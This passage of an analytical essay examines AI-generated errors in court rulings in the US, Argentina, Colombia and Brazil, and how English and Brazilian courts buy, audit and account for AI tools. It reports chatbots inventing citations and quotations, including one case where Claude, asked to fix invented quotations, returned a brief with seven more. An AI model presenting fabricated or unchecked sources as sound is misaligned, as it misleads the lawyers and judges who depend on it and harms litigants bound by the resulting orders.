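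A lawyer in Louisiana made a similar mistake in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). After his clerk found invented quotations in a brief, he asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more and fined him $1,000. In both cases somebody treated the known errors as the only ones. Once a reader has found one invented source, the whole document needs checking.

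The state appealed against the injunction to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas. MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use* (2026) reports that, before the hearing, the panel told the lawyers to be ready to discuss moving the case to another judge, "especially in light of the use of AI". One of the appeal judges asked whether the panel could be confident that the invented citations had not swayed the decision (Brewer, *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*, 2026). The ruling, quoted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), treats *Cousins* as a discovery made at that hearing, on 31 August 2026, although the legal press had reported it thirteen months earlier.

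On 22 October the Fifth Circuit set aside the injunction and ordered that a different judge take over the case. The panel also found serious legal errors, so the injunction would probably have been set aside even without the invented material. The AI errors mattered more to the change of judge. One part of the test for moving a case to another judge is whether the first judge would have substantial difficulty putting aside views that the appeal court has rejected. According to the passages in The National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026), the panel reasoned that Wingate had removed the false facts without explaining why the order should stand without them. It also thought that, after the embarrassment, he would be tempted to prove his first view was right.

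This is tougher than the approach in *Loomis*, where the sentencing judge said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the risk score and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted his word. Wingate also said that the false material had played no part in his reasoning, but the Fifth Circuit asked why, in that case, he had included it. That is the better response, and an appeal court could ask the same of any judge who says that a tool made no difference, provided the court knows that she used one.

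As well as correcting the decision, the opinion accused Wingate of issuing "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications" and of manipulating the law, "apparently to satisfy a policy agenda". The third judge on the panel, Haynes, concurred only in the last paragraph, so only two judges seem to have supported the harshest passages. Accusations about a judge's motives normally belong in a conduct inquiry, where the judge can answer them. He is not a party to the appeal and has no right of reply there. The published facts justify the criticism of Wingate's checking, but they don't establish the claim about his motives, since an unchecked AI draft would contain much the same errors whatever he thought of the law.

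### When a lawyer's AI draft becomes the court's order

Many American trial judges ask the winning side to draft the order, so AI-written text can end up in a ruling even if nobody in the court uses AI. The best-known early case is *Shahid v. Esaam*, which the Georgia Court of Appeals decided in June 2025. A wife had asked a trial court to reopen her divorce, and the judge refused in an order that the husband's lawyer had prepared. On appeal, the wife pointed out that two of the cases cited in the order did not exist. The appeals court set the order aside and imposed a $2,500 penalty on the lawyer.

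Georgia's Supreme Court dealt with a more serious case in May 2026. Hannah Payne, who is serving life for murder, had asked for a new trial. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia High Court Admonishes D.A.'s Office* (2026) reproduces the court's account. Prosecutor Deborah Leslie largely wrote the order refusing the request, and it cited some cases that did not exist and others that did not support the point. She admitted that AI had generated the citations and that she had not verified them.

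Payne's lawyer had not noticed the invented cases, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court* (2026). The chief justice raised them at the hearing, where Leslie wrongly told him that they had not been in the order. The court suspended her from appearing before it for six months. It told the trial judge to write a new ruling without help from either side's lawyers, and urged all the state's trial judges to review draft orders on the assumption that AI may have helped prepare them.

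A month later the Georgia Court of Appeals partly set aside a ruling in a race discrimination case against a school district because the trial judge's order, which the plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted, relied on at least one invented case. CBS News' *Georgia appeals court warns against AI-generated fake legal citations* reports that the court called the lawyer's conduct "troubling" and the judge's failure to notice "regrettable".

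A six-month suspension is much more severe than being called "regrettable". The lawyers created the errors, and it makes sense to treat that as worse than missing them. But the judge's signature turned a bad draft into an order that kept a woman in prison, and checking a citation takes minutes. Grassley argues that federal judges should meet a higher standard than lawyers because their rulings bind people. That is a good reason to expect more care from judges, but a weaker reason to punish them more harshly, because judicial independence requires some protection from punishment that lawyers don't need.

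California may be moving towards disciplining judges for unchecked use of AI. In *Campos v. Munoz*, a 2026 appeal, the court reprimanded a trial judge who had signed an order without checking the citations the parties supplied. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Yvonne Campos, a San Diego judge, told a conference that the ruling put judges on notice that they can be disciplined for signing AI-generated work unchecked. This is her reading of the case, and she gave no example of a judge disciplined on that ground.

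Oklahoma's state bureau of investigation has questioned a judge about his use of AI. *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (December 2026), a note by the law firm Dechert, reports that he told an investigator he had used ChatGPT for research, and that his order cited two cases that do not exist. The note gives no outcome.

### Cases from Latin America

In October 2025 an appeal court in the Argentine province of Chubut annulled a robbery conviction because the trial judge had left a chatbot's remark in the judgment. The remark described the section that followed as re-edited, without citations, and ready to copy and paste. The appeal judges said they could not reconstruct the trial judge's reasoning, ordered a new trial before a different judge and referred his conduct to the province's highest court.

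This ruling goes further than the Canadian and English rulings on copying, which let a judgment stand if it showed that the judge had engaged with the loser's case. The Chubut court treated reasoning that could not be traced as a defect in itself. That protects defendants better, but only if a court finds out that the judge used AI, and this conviction would probably have survived if the judge had deleted the one line that revealed it.

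Colombia's Constitutional Court took a milder view in its ruling T-323 of 2024, on the case about the autistic child's healthcare. The judge in that case had asked ChatGPT legal questions and printed the answers in his judgment. The Court accepted that he had reached his decision and given reasons for it before he used the tool, so the tool had not replaced him and the family had received a fair hearing. It left the outcome in place, warned judges about the risks and told the body that administers the judiciary to issue guidelines.

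The outcome therefore depended on the order of events, which the Constitutional Court had to infer from the judgment itself. A dated note of the judge's first view would have been better evidence.

Brazil's National Council of Justice, which supervises the courts, opened an inquiry in November 2023 into a federal judge whose ruling cited invented precedents of a higher court. The losing side's lawyer had discovered that they did not exist. The judge called it a mistake and attributed it to a staff member and a heavy workload.

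| Case | Fault in the ruling | Who noticed | What happened to the ruling | What happened to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neals, New Jersey | Invented quotations, misreported outcomes | The defendants' lawyers | Withdrawn; same result in a new opinion | New rules in his chambers |
| Wingate, Mississippi | Invented parties, witnesses, quotations and a case | The state's lawyers; later the press | Replaced; the appeal court set aside the later injunction | Lost the case to another judge; public rebuke |
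| *Shahid*, Georgia | Two invented cases | The losing side | Set aside | No penalty; the lawyer paid $2,500 |
| Payne, Georgia | Invented and misused cases | The Supreme Court | Set aside | Told to write a new order; the prosecutor received a suspension |
| Chubut, Argentina | A chatbot's remark | The appeal court | Annulled | Referred to the province's highest court |
| T-323, Colombia | None; the judge printed the tool's answers | The judge disclosed it | Stood | No penalty |
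| Brazil | Invented precedents | The losing side's lawyer | | Inquiry |

### Why somebody catches a false citation

None of the courts that issued the faulty rulings in the table found the error beforehand. Most of the people who did find the errors were opponents of the rulings, who had a motive to look and often already knew the facts. CorMedix knew what its managers had said, and Mississippi's lawyers knew who the defendants were because they represented them. Readers without such knowledge can still search for a cited case.

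Opponents do not always look for errors, as the Payne case shows. Damien Charlotin, a French researcher, keeps a database of court documents with AI errors. The Straits Times reported that it had 1,600 examples from 35 countries in June 2026, up from nearly 250 reported by The Washington Times in August 2025. The database relies on contributions from the public and mostly concerns lawyers and people representing themselves. The rise reflects both more use of AI and more people looking for errors, in unknown proportions, so it can't show how often judges make such errors.

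Undue deference to a machine shows none of the signs that expose a false citation. If a risk score leads a judge to detain someone, the score is real, the prosecutor has no reason to object and, as in the invented bail court, nobody can tell from the file that the score changed the decision. The known cases include only errors that a reader can find on the page, so they are a poor guide to what goes wrong when judges use AI.

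If courts learned only from scandals, they would check little besides citations. Wingate's new rule requires staff to print every cited case, which would have caught *Cousins* but not an omission.

### What an appeal can miss

Few cases reach an appeal court, and an appellant must usually know what went wrong. In a hypothetical example, a court's judges rely on AI summaries in 1,000 judgments, and omissions from the summaries change the result in 40. If one losing party in ten appeals, four of the 40 cases reach a higher court. If only one of those four appellants has noticed the omission, the other 39 wrong judgments stand. Invented quotations are easier to correct because they may not need an appeal. CorMedix's lawyers, for example, got the opinion withdrawn with one letter.

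Appeal courts also defer to trial judges on facts. In the English case *Volpi v Volpi* (2022), the Court of Appeal restated the rule that an appeal court must assume the trial judge considered all the evidence unless there is a compelling reason to think otherwise. That assumption is sensible when the judge sat through the trial and read the papers, but it is doubtful when the judge read a summary instead. In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), the US Supreme Court criticised judges who adopt findings drafted by the winning side's lawyer, but held that such findings are still the judge's own and that an appeal court can overturn them only for clear error. Courts will probably extend the same deference to findings drafted by AI, unless somebody persuades them that deference depends on the judge having weighed the evidence.

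An appeal court may not know whether the judge used AI. In *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, about Texas's election law, the Fifth Circuit commented in February 2026 on a newspaper interview in which the trial judge, Rodriguez, described using AI on a case of that kind. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reports that the court called it "uncertain" whether he meant this case. JetStream (2026), a company that publishes advice on AI, objected that Rodriguez had run the evidence through the tool only after writing his opinion, to compare the results. If that is right, he was criticised for talking openly about a harmless experiment, which gives other judges a reason to say nothing. A note in the court's record of whether and how he used AI would have settled the question.

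Appeal courts also have heavy caseloads and may use the same AI tools as the courts below. Suppose a tool leaves a decisive document out of its summary of one file in twenty. If a clerk at the appeal court works without the tool and independently misses the document in one file in twenty, both will miss it in only one file in 400. If the appeal court uses the same tool on the same papers, the tool may repeat the omission almost every time, so both courts could miss the document in close to one file in twenty. The appeal would then catch few of these omissions unless the appellant pointed them out.

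The same problem affects citation checks. Neals and Wingate both mention that the software their staff use to check citations contains AI, though their clerks verify its output. An appeal court can protect itself fairly easily by finding out which tool the trial judge used and having a person read the documents that the losing side considers most important.

### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), describes how people blame the nearest human when a system fails, even if that person had little control over it. In a moral crumple zone, a person takes the blame and so protects the system and those who built it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the control-room operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed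 in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

The idea fits some judges. A ministry could buy a summarising tool, keep caseloads so high that judges have about half an hour for each case, and issue a rule that judges are responsible for everything they sign. If a summary then leaves out an email, the judge is held responsible, and nobody asks why the ministry bought the tool or how it expected her to read the file. Interim guidance for the United States federal courts usefully includes the people who approve the use of AI, reminding both them and judges that they are accountable for work done with it, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025).

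The comparison is limited because a pilot in a failing aircraft has seconds to act, while a judge can usually put the summary aside and read the documents, or adjourn. She has much more control than Elish's operators, and a system of accountability that excused her whenever a tool failed would be worthless. Her excuse that she had no time to check should count only as far as the evidence supports it, which is another reason for courts to record how much time their judges have.

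In the actual cases, the blame mostly moved down from the judge to an intern, a clerk, another staff member or a lawyer. The danger is that an assistant or a tool becomes the judge's excuse. Neals's intern deserved some blame for breaking the rules and hiding it. But an intern cannot issue an opinion in a federal judge's name. Someone in chambers issued it, and the judge was responsible for the review that should have caught the errors. The Fifth Circuit was somewhat sarcastic about the tool as an excuse, suggesting that it was "being charitable" to suppose that Wingate's "AI agent" had manipulated the law.

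Experiments suggest that the public is willing to blame AI. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two studies, each with 200 participants, who read short accounts of bail decisions in which a human or an AI program advised or decided. Participants blamed the AI about as much as a human who did the same task. They attributed more responsibility to humans in other senses, such as having duties in the task and obligations afterwards, but they expected both to justify their decisions.

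This is weak support for Albright's idea that a recommendation shields a judge from some of the blame for a lenient decision, because the studies compared an AI with a human in the same role. To test this idea, researchers would have to compare how much people blame a judge who followed a recommendation with how much they blame one who made the same decision alone. Rating a short story online is also very different from voting a judge out of office. The finding that people expect a program to justify itself may be more useful, because a program can't answer to anyone in the way that accountability requires. Blaming the program has no consequences unless somebody passes the blame on to the supplier or the court that bought it.

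Holding one person accountable also doesn't make the others involved less accountable. Neals's intern could answer to the law school for secretly using ChatGPT, while Neals answered for what his chambers issued. If the court had provided the tool, the officials who chose it could have answered for that as well.

### What a conduct inquiry could ask

A conduct inquiry needs questions it can answer without deciding who should have won the case. It could ask what the judge read before she signed, who else checked the draft, and whether she had received a warning about the same practice. It could also ask whether, once she learned of the error, she rechecked the whole ruling, told the parties what had happened, and kept the faulty version on file.

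A judge's conduct after discovering the error seems the fairest basis for discipline, because by then she knows that the tool or the assistant is unreliable and can no longer claim to have trusted it. On the published facts, Neals removed his opinion a day after the lawyers' letter and issued a new one within a month, though the new opinion could have explained what happened more fully. Wingate also acted within days, but he left an invented case in the replacement and then relied on it, and he gave no public explanation until a senator asked. For a first lapse that the judge promptly corrects and explains, private advice and a published account of the error should normally be enough. Repeating the lapse after a warning, or hiding it, would justify a reprimand. Removal should be for much worse conduct, such as lying to the inquiry or knowingly letting a tool decide cases.

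Heavier penalties would give judges a reason to hide their use of AI. The Chubut judge's copying was discovered because he forgot to delete a line, while the Colombian judge disclosed his use of ChatGPT himself. If a court punished both in the same way, other judges would learn to delete such lines and say nothing. A court that wants judges to report their own mistakes has to treat those who do so noticeably better.

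Consistent treatment also requires someone to track cases. In October 2025 the Administrative Office told Grassley that it knew only anecdotally of incidents in which judges had taken action over AI in lawyers' and litigants' filings, and did not track them nationally. Its letter also doesn't mention any count of errors in judges' own orders. Without such tracking, a chief judge who receives a complaint about an invented citation cannot find out how colleagues elsewhere handled similar complaints.

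## Accounting for the money and time spent on AI

Courts do not reliably count AI errors, and some do not publish what AI costs them. In February 2026 the Ministry of Justice received a parliamentary question about the cost of its proposed AI assistant for HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), the agency that runs the courts of England and Wales. The courts minister, Sarah Sackman, replied on 9 March that the ministry had not published a single estimate, because costs and benefits depend on how each tool is used. Parallel Parliament's *HM Courts and Tribunals Service* (2026) reproduces the answer. In another answer that day, also on Parallel Parliament, the ministry confirmed that it had not published an estimate of the time saved by AI transcription of hearings.

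Transcription and scheduling tools have different costs, but the ministry could publish a figure for each. Sackman promised that any wider use would need an approved business case covering affordability and value for money, though this will help outsiders only if they can read it.

Some larger sums are public. The government and the judiciary agreed £2.785 billion for courts and tribunals in 2026/27, up from £2.538 billion, according to AJ Bell's *UK Justice Secretary David Lammy to push for more use of AI*. The Ministry of Justice's Justice AI Unit received an extra £12 million, according to Solicitor News' *Lammy pledges £4.5million lifeline for LawtechUK and expands court AI*. The unit also works for other parts of the ministry, so its budget doesn't show what the courts spend on AI.

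### Who answers for what

In England and Wales, three groups share responsibility for a court's AI tool, so when something goes wrong, each can truthfully say that another is responsible.

| Who | What they answer for | What they can say about a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry and HMCTS | Funding and buying the tool | Independent judges decide how to use it |
| The judiciary's leaders | Rules on use, deployment to judges, training | The ministry controls the money |
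| The judge | Her working time, her accounts, her financial interests and what she does with the tool | The court supplied the tool and set the caseload |

Ministers already answer questions about judges' use of AI by pointing to judicial independence. When an MP asked in November 2025 what the justice secretary was doing to ensure that judges use AI safely and transparently, Sackman replied that the judiciary was constitutionally independent and had its own policies (Parallel Parliament's *Courts* (2025)). A month later Baroness Levitt, another justice minister, began her answer to a similar question in the same way (Parallel Parliament). Judges have long pointed out that no public funds go directly to them. Both statements are correct, but together they leave nobody obliged to explain whether a tool that the ministry paid for and judges use was worth the price.

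In July 2025 the Judicial Office, which supports the judges, bought 300 licences for Microsoft's Copilot 365 for senior judges. Sackman described it to Parliament as an office of the ministry (Parallel Parliament). According to Le Sueur's chapter in *Accountability in the Contemporary Constitution*, however, its staff, about 190 people at the time, reported directly to the Lord Chief Justice and not to ministers. This makes it unclear who would have to explain if half the licences went unused. Sackman's answer did not give a price, but the question had been about timing.

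Le Sueur argues that ministerial responsibility is no longer enough, because reforms since 2005 have spread budgets and powers over the courts beyond one department. England and Wales used to have courts boards, whose members included judges, lay magistrates and local people, to review how the Lord Chancellor ran the courts. Parliament provided for their abolition in 2011. A simpler arrangement would suit AI. The ministry and the judiciary would publish one joint account of each tool's price, purpose, users and results, and each would name an official to answer questions about it.

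Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ), the country's highest court for most questions of federal law, has its own internal auditors. They can audit a contract from the purchase to its use in judges' chambers without extending the audit to a ministry. Their weakness is that they report to the president of the court they audit. In the STJ's *Relatório de Atividades 2025* (2026), the head of the audit unit formally declares that nobody interfered with its work or restricted its access to documents.

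### Stating the need and testing the tool

Before buying an AI tool, a court should write down the problem it wants to solve, so that someone can later check whether the tool solved it. *Principles and Practices for Using AI Responsibly and Effectively in Courts* (2025), a guide for American state courts from the Thomson Reuters Institute and the National Center for State Courts, lists "What problem am I trying to solve?" first among its questions about any proposed use.

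The English transcription projects are meant to meet several needs. Legal Futures reports in *From dispute resolution to listing* that the ministry hoped its own tools would reduce delay and its reliance on costly outside suppliers. Sackman told Parliament that the main reason for transcribing hearings was openness. Carey reports in *HMCTS to pilot AI transcription service for court records* that victims have had to pay hundreds and sometimes thousands of pounds for a transcript. If the aim is openness, the ministry should measure how accurate the transcripts are and what victims pay for them. If the aim is faster judgments, it should measure how long judges take to produce them. The ministry should choose its measure in advance, because otherwise it can report whichever one gives the best result.

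In an undated note, the Brazilian law firm BMA quotes the aims of two projects in the STJ's technology plan. One was meant to reduce the workload in judges' chambers. The other would predict the grounds on which a lower court had refused to let an appeal go forward, so that staff spend less time analysing them. The second project would be easier to evaluate, because the court could time that analysis before and after the change.

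HMCTS will judge its pilot of AI for listing, the scheduling of cases, partly by its effect on accuracy and "associated rework" (Parallel Parliament). These are good criteria, and including rework matters because it counts the time people spend correcting the tool's mistakes.

Few published evaluations are that thorough. Sargeant mapped 45 AI and data tools in use or development in British administrative, civil and family justice for *Artificial intelligence and justice*, a review commissioned by the Nuffield Foundation, and found public evaluations for only a small minority. The evaluations relied on users' estimates of the time they saved, and none of the UK evaluations she found tested whether human oversight worked. Users' estimates are weak evidence because users compare the tool with their memory of doing the job by hand and may not count the time they spent checking. Sargeant also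 warns that suppliers and departments tend to be optimistic when they evaluate their own tools.

Judicial Transcribe, which turns hearings into notes for judges, is now used across the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, the tribunal that hears appeals against immigration decisions. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer* attributes the national rollout to successful pilots, but gives no price, error rate or time saved. It lists the tool's entry under the government's transparency standard for algorithms as still in progress, so the ministry rolled the tool out nationally before completing that entry.

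HMCTS has good reason not to rush the adoption of AI. Its £1.3 billion reform programme included a digital case system for the criminal courts, and in September 2022 HMCTS paused the rollout after finding that the system had failed to send more than 3,000 important notifications (New Law Journal, *Court reform under fire*, 2023). The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, criticised HMCTS for putting delivery "at pace" before "sustainable change", according to Legal Futures' *NAO castigates "rushed" court modernisation programme*. The programme was not about AI, but a hurried AI rollout could easily repeat its mistakes.

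In January 2026, the STJ's technology commission decided that training in judges' chambers should wait until after a change to the interface of Logos, one of the court's systems (STJ's *Ata da Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação* (2026)). This was sensible, because staff would otherwise have spent publicly funded time learning an interface that was about to change.

### Suppliers' interests and gifts

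Computer Weekly reports that David Lammy, the deputy prime minister and justice secretary, set out his plans for more AI in the courts at the Microsoft AI Tour. Sargeant writes that Lammy described his ministry there as one of the fastest-growing users of Microsoft's Copilot in government. Neither account suggests anything improper, but a minister who has celebrated a product's growth at its maker's event will find it harder to announce later that it did not work.

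Suppliers also influence the advice that courts receive. The Thomson Reuters Institute, which issued the American guide jointly with the National Center for State Courts, belongs to a company that sells legal AI. Most of the guide's advice is sound, and some of it is strict, such as its rule against automating decisions about imprisonment or housing. But none of its nine questions about a proposed use is about what the tool will cost the court or whether something cheaper would do. This may be because the guide is mainly about ethics, but courts need another source of advice on money.

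Anyone who helps choose a tool should declare any shares in a bidder and any paid work, travel, hospitality or free subscriptions from one, and should take no part in the choice if the interest is more than trivial. The declaration should also cover the maker of the underlying model, because legal products often run on another company's model. Judges need a further rule for cases in which the supplier is a party. Using Copilot at work, like using Word, is not a reason to withdraw from a case involving Microsoft, but giving a paid speech at the company's conference could be.

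A free trial of an AI tool is a gift to the court, even if no individual gains from it. After six months, judges are used to the tool and have stored work in it, so the supplier is in a strong position to set a price. A court should apply the same tests to a free trial as to a purchase, and agree a contract and an end date.

A purchase can also favour one supplier even when nobody involved stands to gain. In four procurement files, the STJ's auditors found weaknesses in how the court justified its choice of particular technical solutions. These included setting highly specialised requirements and disregarding alternatives or bids received, which created a risk of steering the contract. The audit report does not specify whether any of these contracts was for AI. An official who knows one product well can easily write its features into the requirements, and this could happen with a chatbot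 that judges already like.

### What the contract should settle

The same auditors found that the court had estimated prices from too few sources. It had also bought services in abstract units, such as credits, "hits" and agents, without showing how these related to actual use.

Suppliers often sell generative AI in credits, and a court's costs can rise if the supplier changes how much a credit covers. If a credit covers ten pages, a 180-page eviction file uses 18 credits and a 5,000-page trial transcript uses 500. If the supplier then cuts this to five pages, the court's costs double although the price of a credit stays the same. A contract priced by the page would not allow this.

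| Subject | What the contract should provide | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Access for auditors | Auditors may inspect usage logs, error reports and test results | They see invoices but not what the court got for its money |
| Court data | The court controls what goes in and comes out, and the supplier may not train models on it | Sealed files help to improve a product that the supplier sells to others |
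| Price changes | Units the court can count, a limit on increases, and notice | The price rises after judges have come to depend on the tool |
| New versions | Notice before the supplier replaces the model, and time to test the new one | The court's test results describe a tool it no longer has |
| Exit | The supplier hands over saved outputs in a usable form and helps with the move | The court keeps paying because appeals depend on records in the supplier's system |

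The American guide recommends the clause on data. The other clauses protect the tests, records and audits on which accountability for AI depends.

Leaving an AI supplier is hardest when a whole court system depends on it. In a dissertation on the AI tools of Brazil's Supreme Court, Macedo calls dependence on foreign technology a critical challenge. The court has moved from predictive tools such as Victor to MARIA, which helps write judicial documents. Macedo notes that some newer models, such as DeepSeek, can run offline. A court that runs a model on its own machines can keep the exact version a judge used until the appeal is over, but it has to pay for the machines and for staff who can maintain them.

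In England and Wales, the Ministry of Justice's principle is to build or buy once and use the result many times, which it expects to reduce cost and duplicated effort (*AI Action Plan for Justice*). This approach probably will, and a single large customer can bargain harder. But if the contract were bad, all the courts would have to leave it together.

### Free and personal accounts

None of these clauses applies when a clerk pastes a witness statement into a free chatbot at home. The clerk has accepted the supplier's standard terms, but the court is not a party to them, so it cannot demand the logs, forbid training on the text or insist that the supplier delete it. The intern who used ChatGPT in Judge Neals's chambers broke an oral rule, but no staff rule could have given the court contractual rights against the company.

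Paying for a personal subscription solves little, because a judge who retires or a clerk who moves to a law firm keeps the account and any case material in it. An appeal court or an auditor may then never learn that this public work exists.

Unofficial use also distorts the accounting. Suppose a court compares judges who have an official AI tool with judges who do not, when a third of its judges already use free chatbots. The comparison group includes people with AI help, so the official tool will seem to save less time than it does. Unused licences might mean that judges do not want AI or that they prefer their own chatbot accounts. Sargeant notes that judges' informal use of AI sits outside any design or pilot process, so the court learns nothing from its successes or failures.

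A ban works badly if the court offers no alternative. The ministry gave judges a secure version of Copilot after an assessment of the data protection risks, which seems a sensible use of money even if the tool saves little time. A court with such a tool can fairly insist that nobody enters case material anywhere else. The American guide also recommends that courts plan how to respond when private information accidentally leaks into a model.

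### After the purchase

HMCTS runs more than 185 contracts with suppliers and buys an average of 86 new ones a year, according to its *Annual Report 2026* (2026), so officials have many other contracts to attend to besides those for AI. Outside pressure may help, since the National Audit Office promises in *The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026) to challenge poor value for money as the public sector adopts AI.

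An ordinary audit of the accounts will not be enough. The STJ's auditors examined about R$2.5 billion of spending and gave a clean opinion on the court's 2025 accounts, in the same year that their other work identified the weak price research. Both findings can be correct because an accounts audit checks whether the court recorded its spending correctly and followed the law, while a value-for-money audit checks whether it paid a reasonable price for something it needed. A value-for-money audit requires people who understand the product. The STJ's audit staff completed 2,865 hours of training in 2025, of which 30 were on AI, and their report lists AI among the subjects in which the unit must improve.

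Each year, a court should record what it paid per judgment for each AI tool, how many licences judges used, how long the work took including checks, and any errors found. The contract should end unless somebody uses those figures to justify renewing it.

### Two ways to count the same saving

In a hypothetical court, judges write 2,000 judgments a year. An AI drafting tool saves two hours on each, but checking the draft properly adds 1.2 hours. Judges' time costs 150 an hour, and the licence costs 100,000 a year.

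| | Checking ignored | Checking counted |
|---|---|---|
| Value of 4,000 hours saved on drafting | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Cost of 2,400 hours of checking | Left out | −360,000 |
| Licence | −100,000 | −100,000 |
| Net gain | 500,000 | 140,000 |

An official who reports a figure that leaves out the time spent checking AI output is not necessarily dishonest. The licence appears on an invoice and the time saved on drafting appears in a survey, but the court receives no invoice for checking.

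Targets based on the full time saving can leave judges no time to check the tool's work. Suppose a court's judges have 16,000 hours a year for writing judgments, and each judgment took eight hours before the tool arrived. With the tool and proper checks, a judgment takes 7.2 hours, so the judges can write about 2,220 a year. If a ministry assumes the full two-hour saving, it expects each judgment to take six hours and sets a target of about 2,670. The judges can reach that target within their hours only by skipping the checks altogether, and those with a growing backlog can work this out without being told.

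Relying on the first figure also weakens the court when it negotiates. If the supplier asks for 300,000 for next year's licence, a court that believes the 500,000 figure will still expect to gain 300,000, when it will actually lose 60,000.

The gain of 140,000 depends on the tool saving two hours on each draft. If it saves only 1.5 hours, the gain becomes a loss of 10,000. An audit in which colleagues decide 50 of the cases afresh, at six hours each, would cost another 45,000. Most of the gain is also time rather than money. The court pays the supplier in cash and gets 1,600 hours of salaried judges' time, which is worth something only if the judges spend it on other cases or on better judgments.

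The closest real example comes from the probation service, which supervises offenders in the community. Its staff use a tool called Justice Transcribe to record and summarise meetings. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) reports that they had used it for over 800,000 meetings by 2 June 2026. The ministry assumed that each use saved about ten minutes, which gives 133,333 hours. It labelled this total illustrative and warned that it took no account of the quality of the summaries or how staff used them. It did not state whether the ten minutes allowed for time spent correcting the summary.

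Only the number of meetings in that calculation was observed, so the estimated saving will rise whenever staff use the tool more, even if they spend longer correcting its output. Users seem happy, with an average rating of 4.7 out of 5 in more than 63,000 reviews, but the reviews were voluntary and measure satisfaction, not accuracy.

In February, the ministry published the same kind of estimate for the first 150,000 meetings, 25,000 hours, and expressly called it illustrative, as Solicitor News' *Justice transcribes data records over 1 million probation meetings, summarised* notes. On the ministry's own website, *Building a faster, fairer, and more accessible system with AI* quotes Lammy describing the trials, without that label, as "saving 25,000 hours of time". The ministry also has a reason to prefer large figures, because it expects more funding "as we demonstrate impact", according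 to its *AI action plan for justice* (2025).

A court can avoid most of this by publishing the time saved alongside the time spent checking, and by basing any target on the difference.

### The cost of refusing a tool

A court that turns down a useful tool also has to justify its use of public resources. The immigration tribunal had a record backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals, nearly double the number a year earlier, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. The people appealing are waiting to learn whether they may stay in the country, and the state often supports them in the meantime. Sargeant, who is critical of the evidence for these tools, accepts that a faster and more accessible system itself contributes to access to justice.

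This argument is strong, and the invented court supports it. For 100,000, the court could buy about 670 hours of extra judges' time, while the tool frees 1,600 hours after checking. A court that refused the tool because AI is risky would be choosing longer delays, and it should have to explain that choice as fully as a court that buys such a tool. But the comparison depends on measuring the saving correctly. If the tool saved only 1.5 hours a draft, it would free 600 hours, and hiring would be the better use of the money. AJ Bell quotes an opponent of some of the government's plans, who makes the related point that AI cannot replace investment in court buildings and staff.

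Targets that assume judges use the tool are harder to defend than the tool itself. They make the tool close to compulsory, because a judge who prefers to read the file and write her own draft will fall behind. The ministry would then influence how she reaches her decisions without mentioning any particular case. The pressure is worse in asylum appeals, where the government is a party. If her promotion or reappointment depended on meeting the target, she would be in much the same position as the temporary Scottish judges whose renewal was up to the chief prosecutor.

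Courts still need some measure of their pace, because litigants who wait three years have a legitimate complaint and taxpayers are entitled to know what their money buys. Judicial independence is safer if senior judges set the targets, apply them to whole courts rather than individual judges, and include time for checking AI output. The ministry can properly ask why a court with a new tool is no faster than before. If the judges reply that checking took up the time saved on drafting, the ministry should be able to verify this in the court's figures, and should accept the answer if the figures support it.
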